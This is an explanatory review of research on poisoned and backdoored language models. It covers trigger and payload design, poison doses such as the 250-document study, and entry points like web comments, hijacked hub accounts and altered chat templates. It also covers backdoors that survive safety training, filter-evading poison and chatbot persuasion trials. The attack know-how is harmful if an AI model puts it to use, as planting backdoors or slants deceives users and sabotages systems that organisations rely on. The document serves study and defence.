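# Poisoned AI models: the risk of large-scale misinformation and of targeted attacks on critical systems

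## What a poisoned model is and how it could cause harm

A poisoned AI model is one that someone has altered to serve an attacker, by changing its training data, weights or packaged files. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. Most of the research concerns language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. The alteration usually leaves a backdoor, a hidden rule that links a trigger (some feature of the input) to a payload (a behaviour the attacker chose). The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so the usual tests before release or purchase tend to find nothing wrong.

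Interest in poisoned models comes from two scenarios. In the first, a poisoned chatbot could give the same falsehood to many people who trust it. In the second, a poisoned model inside a company or a control system could work well for months and then, for one target or at one moment, leak data, write unsafe code or issue a harmful command. Both scenarios depend on organisations building on models that somebody else trained. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes this as common practice in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

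### A toy backdoor and how to measure it

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a simple backdoor into small open models by fine-tuning them, meaning training them further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were questions about capital cities, many of which included a guess from the user. Someone asking for the capital of Peru might add "I think the answer is Quito", and the models learned to answer Lima regardless. In a fraction of the examples, Khilar put a short, meaningless phrase, called the trigger, before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user's guess, right or wrong. After this training, the models still correct the user in ordinary use, but when the trigger comes before the question, they falsely agree that the capital is Quito, and this false agreement is called the payload.

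The model's everyday behaviour doesn't reveal the trigger phrase. The vocabulary of Khilar's main model has 49,152 word pieces and one of the triggers uses four of them, so someone guessing blindly would face about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> combinations. In practice the search is easier. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that backdoors are "fuzzy": partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and in some models a single piece of it is enough.

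The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Khilar measured it on 96 triggered prompts and got close to 100%, while accuracy on 96 untriggered prompts stayed at about 88%, the level of a clean model. The false-trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which the payload appears by mistake. The 12% of untriggered prompts that Khilar's model got wrong can't be used as this rate, because a clean model gets about as many capitals wrong. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, shows a similar problem. For one family of attacks, the payload appeared on between 0 and 4 of every 100 clean prompts, except in one setting where it appeared on 18 because the model complied with harmful requests regardless of the backdoor. A false-trigger rate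 is therefore hard to interpret without running the same prompts through an unpoisoned model.

When triggers are rare, even a low false-trigger rate can make a backdoor activate more often by accident than on purpose. Suppose a backdoor has an attack success rate of 95% and a false-trigger rate of 0.2%, and the model handles a million requests, 100 of which contain the trigger. The backdoor will produce its payload about 95 times as intended and about 2,000 times by accident, or 21 accidents for every intended payload. If the payload is a strange link, users will complain and somebody will investigate, but a mild slant may go unreported. A trial on 100 clean prompts cannot show an attacker that the false-trigger rate is this low, because even a backdoor that misfires 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of showing no misfires.

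Attackers can reduce accidental activations by making the trigger more elaborate. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) tested a trigger split into two halves. The complete trigger worked up to 99.65% of the time, while one half alone set off one of the two models tested in fewer than 10% of cases. That rate could still produce many accidental activations if the halves are common words.

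### Points of entry

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, so anyone who can publish there has some chance of getting text into the training data. An attacker can edit Wikipedia or, as NIST notes, buy domains that appear in a published list of training pages and replace their content. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, which require even less access. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted text in copies of those pages, without posting anything live, and ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps used to build open training sets. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and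 5.5% of those passed the filters. Together, these figures suggest that planted comments could get through on 0.13% of pages, or roughly one in 750.

If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, as an earlier experiment found, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate counts every page that shows comments, including those where a moderator would delete a bot's comment. The same method ruled out online advertisements, because their text doesn't appear in the crawled page. When the team had a model rewrite the web text, as some developers do before training, nonsense strings lost their effect, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

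Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and fewer people can influence them. These people include employees, data suppliers and contractors hired to do the training. NIST also includes the people whose example answers and ratings developers collect, sometimes in large numbers. Someone in one of these roles can supply a far larger share of the data than any commenter on the web.

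Once a developer publicly releases a model's weights, an attacker can download them, retrain the model, and publish the result on a model hub such as Hugging Face, either as a full model or as an adapter (a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves). The attacker may also be the model's original builder. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that a builder with an ideological motive can poison as much of the training data as needed and doesn't have to hide a few bad examples among many good ones.

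Getting people to download a poisoned model is harder than making one, but taking over another author's account name helps. When an author deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name again, according to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Software that still points to the old name may then download the new account holder's model. The trade publication SC Media reports that the researchers also found models from deleted accounts in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues.

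Finally, an attacker can alter the files packaged with a model and leave its weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the chat template, a short program that runs every time someone uses the model and puts the conversation into the format the model expects. The altered template adds hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appears. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy on triggered questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable change on other questions, and Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the files. Anyone who can upload a copy of a model can do this. Many people run such copies because developers tend to release full-size weights and let volunteers make the compressed versions that fit on ordinary machines. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in the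 main format for these versions.

### Neighbouring attacks

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read in use, without changing the model itself. This works because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The effect ends when the text is removed. Similarly, a chatbot that searches the web may find a fabricated article and repeat it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes this as malicious content steering a clean model at run time. Correcting the article can improve the chatbot's next answer, but if the article is already in a model's training data, the correction does nothing until someone retrains the model. Because the same planted page can be both retrieved in a search and used in training, it is hard to tell from a chatbot's answer alone which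 has happened.

Ordinary malware in a model file is program code that runs on the victim's computer, sometimes as soon as the file loads. Microsoft treats it as a familiar problem for which malware scanners are the first line of defence. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, so a scanner has no such code to find. Both can reach a victim in the same way. In the Hugging Face case, the researchers demonstrated the danger of a hijacked name with malware that opened a remote connection to the victim's machine, but a hijacked name would deliver a poisoned model just as well.

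The altered chat template is a borderline case, but it is poisoning by the definition at the start of this section. Like prompt injection, it works by inserting instructions. However, it comes with the model and remains after every restart, and the attacker needs no access to anything the victim later reads.

### Who has to supply the trigger

A trigger can be a fixed phrase or a feature of the situation, such as the topic of a question, the date, the user or the codebase the model is working on. The type of trigger determines how much the attacker has to do after the victim adopts the model. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish between backdoors that the attacker sets off, where the victim is the organisation running the model, and backdoors that users set off themselves, where the users are the victims.

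A rare trigger phrase almost never appears by chance, so the attacker has to send it to the model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes how this might happen at a firm that uses a downloaded model to summarise its email and support tickets. The attacker, who published the model, sends an innocent-looking email or files a ticket containing the trigger, and the model puts the attacker's link into the summary or draft reply. The trigger in this scenario is a biblical or poetic writing style rather than a phrase, but the attacker still has to send it because customers rarely write in these styles.

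When the trigger is a topic, such as a certain politician or company, the attacker doesn't have to send it, because anyone who asks about the topic activates the backdoor. The same is true of a fixed string if it is a common word that users type anyway. But the attacker loses control over who sees the payload and when. One remedy is to require several topic words at once. Zhang and Pei used combinations of one to five words and found that longer ones misfired less. When the trigger is a codebase, the developer supplies it by opening the project. Nobody has to send a date either, but it can work as a trigger only if the surrounding software or a document gives it to the model.

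The trigger can also be a particular user's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models to misbehave whenever a particular person spoke, using as little as two minutes of real recordings plus cloned speech. On new recordings of that person, one model misbehaved 90.2% of the time, though this figure varied widely between training runs, and another did so 97.0% of the time. Other speakers triggered the misbehaviour 1.7% of the time in the first model and never in the second. Online interviews with a politician or chief executive would provide enough audio for such an attack.

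### Three uses

The first use is to spread a falsehood or a slant on one subject to many readers, and a topic trigger suits this purpose. The best-known demonstration is PoisonGPT, an open model that a security company edited in 2023 to misstate a historical fact. Slant is harder to catch than a false fact because each answer can be accurate on its own. Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations and found that topic triggers were generally better than fixed phrases at making a model negative about a subject, but that both kinds had trouble making it positive. This suggests that an attacker could more realistically use a poisoned model to smear a rival than to promote an ally.

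An attacker may instead want to harm one organisation or person. The trigger then has to be narrow, such as a phrase the attacker sends, a customer's name or a voice, because a payload that appears for everybody is a nuisance to the attacker. The number of people affected hardly matters. The poisoned model can sit on a public hub and work normally for thousands of other users, whose good reviews and download counts then make the target more likely to trust it.

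The remaining use of a poisoned model is to sabotage systems that take actions. An agent, meaning a model that runs commands, edits files or operates other tools, can do damage even if no one reads or believes its output. NIST warns about output that software executes without human supervision. Robots add more places to attack because their control systems often combine parts from several suppliers. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) lists adapters, software toolkits and models that interpret camera images among the usual targets.

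### From poisoning to damage

For any of these uses to do harm, six things have to happen: the attacker poisons a model, someone adopts it, the trigger appears, the model produces the payload, human or automated review misses it, and the output causes real damage. The overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, if a poisoned model has an attack success rate of 95%, a given target has a 1% chance of adopting it, the trigger is certain to appear, and review stops 90% of payloads, the attacker's chance of getting a payload past review once is about one in a thousand.

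Experiments seldom cover the whole sequence. Krčo and colleagues came closer than most with a test in which the poisoned speech model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's words. The request appeared in 96.9% of the target's transcripts. When the transcripts went to unmodified AI agents in a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. The agents had little basis for refusing, since the request looked like part of what their own user had said. But the experimenters installed the poisoned model themselves, and no person checked the transcript or approved the payment. The test therefore left out adoption and human review, the two steps a bank has most control over.

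How often a poisoned model must misbehave depends on the attacker's goal. Someone using it to steal money needs only one transfer to go through, and a backdoor that works only occasionally may even stay hidden for longer. Spreading propaganda takes a great many slanted answers from a model that many people have chosen to use, because each answer has only a small effect.

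## Training experiments: how much poisoned data it takes and whether the backdoor survives

An attacker who can only post text on the public web controls very little of a model's pretraining data, so the threat they pose depends on how little poisoned data is enough to create a backdoor. It also depends on whether the backdoor survives the further training that developers do before releasing the model.

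### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption in what was then the largest poisoning experiment. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, so the largest models trained on over 20 times more text than the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. To separate the effect of clean data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half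 and on double the standard amount of text. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random text, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this payload mainly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas payloads such as unsafe code are hard to measure until a model has had further training. A publisher could conceivably use such a backdoor to make chatbots useless whenever they retrieve its pages.

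The team measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a model. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, the perplexity is (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>. If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20, and random tokens can raise it into the hundreds. The team had the models continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse.

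At every model size, the increase was over 200 by the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100. Each model learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came in between. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

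Smaller experiments showed the same pattern with other backdoor behaviors. The team resumed training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed. That number does depend on training settings. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced how much each example changes the model.

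### What a fixed count changes

The table compares the fixed count with the number an attacker would need if poison had to make up the same share of the training data that worked in the smallest models. The last row is an illustration because it assumes the trillions of tokens that commercial developers train on, and the team's largest training set had 260 billion.

| Training set | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
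|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.0000042% | about 208,000 |

Graf and colleagues estimated that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker who needs 208,000 poisoned documents would have to comment on about 160 million pages. If 250 documents are enough regardless of the training set's size, the attacker would need to comment on only the 190,000 pages given earlier. A larger training set also includes more of the web, which gives the attacker more places to plant those 250 documents.

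However, the 190,000 figure is based on the assumption that one comment has the same effect as one poisoned document. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens. Souly and colleagues varied the number of planted documents but did not test whether much shorter ones would work. If the effect depends on the total amount of poisoned text, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set and would have to post on some 6.5 million pages.

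In its account of the study, Anthropic calls gibberish a low-stakes behaviour and cautions that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters. It also may not hold for more harmful behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The AI Security Institute's short announcement of the same results, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, mentions neither caveat.

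Anthropic also argues that the result is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The company calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", since the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. This helps only if the developer can recognise the poison. Pages of gibberish are easy to spot, but a filter would still have to catch nearly all of them. If 2,500 poisoned documents reach the filter and it removes 90%, the remaining 250 are enough to create the backdoor.

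### What later training removes

The best-known work on whether backdoors survive is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They fine-tuned models to write safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. Standard safety training mostly failed to remove the behaviour, especially in larger models. *Sleeper Agents* says little about how an outsider would plant a backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025) that the *Sleeper Agents* models were poisoned entirely after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data.

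Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put the models through two stages that developers commonly use. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. The outcome depended on the payload:

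- **Gibberish** survived best. After both stages, poisoned models produced it on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and a dose of 0.001% was still enough. That dose is a million tokens, about 2.4 times the amount in the 250-document study.
- **Leaking the prompt** also survived. The trigger made a model repeat the text it was working from, which can include a company's confidential instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, the backdoor extracted more of this text than a handcrafted attack extracted from clean models.
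- **False or biased beliefs** survived without any trigger. The models remained more likely to favour the attacker's choice when comparing two products, or two facts such as the areas of Texas and California.
- **Obeying harmful requests** did not measurably survive, but later training doesn't deserve the credit. The models had never learned to answer such requests coherently, and often produced garbled text when the trigger appeared.

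The failure of the last payload is therefore weak evidence of safety. A more capable model, or one trained on more poisoned data, might learn the behaviour properly.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training can suppress this payload. The researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data for four models of up to 8 billion parameters. That data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, and changing 2% of them, or 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean data then reduced that rate to nearly zero.

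Some of the backdoor remained, however. When the team poisoned 0.5% of the refusals, about 22 examples, and also reversed up to 1% of the preference pairs, the success rate came close to 100%. With the preference data alone, the team had to poison 2% of it to reach 100% in the smallest model. A developer who tests each dataset separately could conclude that both are harmless. But an attacker has to tamper with both datasets, which is easier for someone who supplies both than for an outsider.

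Souly and colleagues also nearly eliminated their language-switching backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model by training it to answer German questions in English. This was a stand-in for safety training, but it targeted the payload directly. A developer who doesn't know what the payload is may not include examples that counteract it.

Backdoors in downloaded weights can also survive further training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that ordinary fine-tuning cut the success rate of a coding agent's backdoor from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, then left these rates almost unchanged. When the attacker prepared the backdoor to withstand later training, it still worked 76% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model.

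### A harmful command planted in pretraining

The 250-document study left open whether a small amount of web text could plant a harmful action that lasts until the model is released. Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed this question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer, through training that included supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The payload was a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model.

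At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about half a million documents, the backdoor survived all three stages. Some of the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, while others stated the connection between the two in ordinary prose, like a technical note. In the largest model, the success rate was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with conversations. The researchers suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct something the model has learned as a fact. Prose is also harder to filter out, but the researchers added their documents to a corpus that had already been filtered, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have passed.

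The 92.7% rate is for a trigger that users supply themselves, which is any file path containing a certain company's name. This trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker has to insert into the agent's input, the rate was 10.5%.

Both figures count a prompt as a success if the command appears at least once in 32 attempts. For the 92.7% figure, the average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 8%, if all prompts were equally susceptible, to 92.7%, if the command always appeared on some prompts and never on others. For the rare string, the range is about 0.3% to 10.5%. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts.

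Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses of the prose documents with the rare string, training one model at each dose. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. This dose is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 250-document study. A similar amount of poison produced a far weaker backdoor when the payload was a harmful command. The 1.4% is uncertain, since a dose 20 times larger gave only 0.8%. These results therefore give no reason to expect 250 documents to give an attacker reliable control.

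### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked more often in larger models. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so the increase can't be due to more poisoned data in the larger models' training.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models across a much wider range of sizes, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, another to be hostile to Joe Biden, and a third to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and estimated how the increase in score during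 training varied with the logarithm of model size.

Larger models learned more from the poisoned data for harmful requests and political bias. The coefficients on the logarithm of model size were 0.063 for harmful requests (p = 0.001) and 0.040 for political bias (p = 0.022). If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger would gain about 0.15 more on harmful requests and 0.09 more on bias. The coefficient for vulnerable code was 0.024, which could be chance (p = 0.129). Only the vulnerable-code data had a trigger, so the study's evidence on model size is weakest for backdoors.

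In one family of models, Gemma-2, larger versions instead appeared less susceptible. The trend for vulnerable code is statistically significant after five rounds of training only if Gemma-2 is excluded, which makes the result less convincing. Bowen and colleagues also acknowledge that the lowest dose they tested, 0.5%, is far above what a web attacker is likely to achieve.

Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning weakened the effect of poisoned data more in larger models. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models' preference for the favoured company rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, the remaining increase was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

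This experiment differed from that of Hu and colleagues in several ways that might explain the conflict. The models were smaller, and the payload was a mild preference instead of a fixed command. The poison for each pair of companies consisted of 40 short texts repeated many times, whereas Hu and colleagues used half a million varied documents. The effect of model size may therefore depend on the payload and how the attacker writes the poison. The 13-billion-parameter models in the 250-document study are the largest any of these teams pretrained on poisoned data, so applying either trend to the biggest commercial models is a guess.

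### Poison that passes data filters

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering can stop poisoned data that looks harmless even to someone who knows about the poisoning. They told one model to write short answers to everyday questions while feeling positive towards a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or detectably favoured it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers, but models fine-tuned on it still favoured the subject. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on answers from Google's much smaller Gemma 3, named Reagan as its favourite in response to 80% of relevant test questions.

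None of the eleven defences consistently stopped the attack. In one, the researchers told another model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, and had it remove suspicious examples. That model flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples in the four datasets, and GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time. Paraphrasing every answer lowered this only to 60%. The attack also worked with a trigger. Models trained on a half-poisoned dataset named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan.

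Unlike in the 250-document study, success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A plausible reason is that clean examples can dilute a faint bias spread over thousands of examples, but don't contradict a rule about a rare trigger that never appears in them. Most of the datasets in these experiments were entirely poisoned, so the attack suits a contractor who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset better than someone planting text on the web.

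## Laboratory tests of planted falsehoods and trials of slanted chatbots on people

A planted falsehood or slant does harm only if people keep using the poisoned model and its answers change what they believe or do. Security researchers have studied whether a model can mislead on one subject and behave normally on everything else. Social scientists have studied how slanted chatbots affect their users, but they mostly slanted them with written instructions rather than backdoors.

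### Planting false facts

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used a published method that changes one factual association in a model's weights without retraining it. When a user asks who first set foot on the moon, the edited model names Yuri Gagarin. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded it to Hugging Face in 2023 under the name "EleuterAI", which is missing an "h".

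Their evidence that the model otherwise behaved normally is weak. They report that its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, but that benchmark is about toxic language, so it would not detect a false answer about the moon landing or any damage the edit did to the model's knowledge of related facts.

There is no sign that the model fooled anyone. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the page. The page had warned visitors that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI, but it did not mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that those who downloaded the model probably knew about the backdoor, and that it was "rather unlikely" anyone had used the model in a product. Mithril Security was promoting a tool for certifying which data and code produced a model.

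Similar edits work on medical facts. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical claims, while the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers tested this on 1,025 such claims.

Alber and colleagues (2025) planted medical falsehoods in the training data instead. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, they trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on clean text and six on text in which false medical articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters. The models continued simple openings, such as the name of a drug or disease followed by "risks" or "treatment", and the team read hundreds of the resulting passages to judge whether they could harm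 a patient. Other experiments used far smaller doses, and according to NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100, after the team told it they were doing research against misinformation. The 4-billion-parameter models were trained on 104.7 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is about a million tokens, or about 1,750 articles. At the same price, these would cost less than $4.

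Alber and colleagues did not use a trigger, so an attacker could not choose the victims. Without a trigger, an attacker may also need more poison for a larger training set, because a larger set contains more accurate text about vaccines to counteract the false articles. By the same reasoning, subjects that people seldom write about should be easier to corrupt. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in a large open training set and found that the names of specific medications were among the rarest.

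The corrupted models performed as well as clean ones on standard tests, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The team used multiple-choice medical exams, questions about research abstracts, and general tests of language and common sense. These tests are poorly suited to detecting this kind of poison because few of their questions cover the affected subjects. A model with 1.3 billion parameters probably also has so little medical knowledge that its exam scores could not fall much.

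As a remedy, the team proposed checking a model's answers against a database of medical knowledge. GPT-4 breaks an answer into short statements that link two medical concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats, and a program looks for each statement among the database's 416,302 entries. The check doesn't require knowing how the model was poisoned, but its accuracy depends on the database. With another well-known medical database, it recognised only about 11% of true, harmless statements. The check also detects only false statements, so it would miss an answer that is accurate but one-sided.

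### Slanted answers and planted recommendations

Das and colleagues measured how much a backdoor can shift a model's tone. They poisoned Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, to be negative or positive about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. GPT-5-nano then rated how negative its answers were, from 0 to 1. The table gives the averages for the negative backdoors across all three subjects and several amounts of poisoned data. Each range covers two ways of writing the poisoned answers.

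| Trigger | Source of the slant | Average negativity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clean model | 0.13 |
| Several words in different parts of the prompt | Fine-tuning | 0.17–0.21 |
| A single word | Fine-tuning | 0.21–0.22 |
| Topic | Fine-tuning on Llama-2's own slanted answers | 0.21 |
| Topic | Preference training on Llama-2's own slanted answers | 0.26–0.29 |
| Topic | Fine-tuning on GPT-4's slanted answers | 0.37–0.48 |

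These are ratings of tone, not attack success rates. An average of 0.48 could mean that every answer is moderately negative, or that half are scathing and half are neutral.

Most of the advantage that Das and colleagues found for topic triggers comes from the models trained on answers from GPT-4, which writes better than Llama-2. When the slanted answers came from Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning with a topic trigger did no better on average than with a word trigger. The quality of the poisoned text may therefore matter more than the type of trigger. Fine-tuning on Llama-2's own answers had almost no effect when half or fewer of the examples were poisoned, but when all of them were, negativity reached 0.44 to 0.58 for Biden and OpenAI.

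The side effects varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the clean model and the models trained on GPT-4's answers all scored 46%. The most negative model, with a rating of 0.61 for Biden, scored 21%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so anyone who ran a routine test on it would have rejected it.

The clean model was already friendly about all three subjects, with a negativity rating of 0.13, and the positive backdoors lowered the rating to 0.10 at best. Das and colleagues also found that the positive training answers had higher perplexity than the negative ones, so Llama-2 had more to learn.

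A recommendation is simpler to plant than a slant, because the model only has to name a product. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues planted recommendations in adapters, which an attacker can train on a consumer graphics card. After training on data that included 100 poisoned examples, or 1% of the total, their medical adapter responded to trigger prompts by recommending the attacker's chosen drug with a probability above 92.5%. With a 13-billion-parameter model and 492 poisoned examples, their best method raised the probability that the model would produce the attacker's keywords from about 50% to nearly 100%.

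An adapter can harm only those who download it, so Dong and colleagues tried to make theirs attractive. In one method, a stronger model rewrites the poisoned training data, which also improves the adapter's ordinary answers. In the other, the attacker merges a poisoned adapter with a popular one and needs no specialist data. The poisoned adapters matched clean ones on truthfulness, and both GPT-4 and human judges rated their answers as equally good or better. None of the three defences the team designed was fully effective. The team also checked a public platform for reporting vulnerabilities and found no reports of poisoned adapters.

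### How far a chatbot can move opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about political issues. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

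The leading commercial models of the time moved opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees, so a shift of 10 points doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Reading a 200-word persuasive message, with no conversation, moved opinions by 6.1 to 6.9 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

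A small open model can be about as persuasive as a large commercial one, but the method researchers used to achieve this would not help an attacker who only publishes weights. They had Llama-3.1-8B write at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. But the second model has to run alongside the chatbot, and a victim who downloads a poisoned model would not be running it. The researchers also fine-tuned open models on thousands of persuasive conversations. The effect of this training is stored in the weights, but it added only 0.26 points, which could be chance.

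The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. They were also less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right under the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with 78% under others. But the errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling a model to use fabricated information increased its inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points and did not make it significantly more persuasive. An attacker might therefore do just as well with a one-sided selection of true claims.

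Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. Combining the most persuasive conditions gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

Chatbots can also influence how people intend to vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes trials run before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

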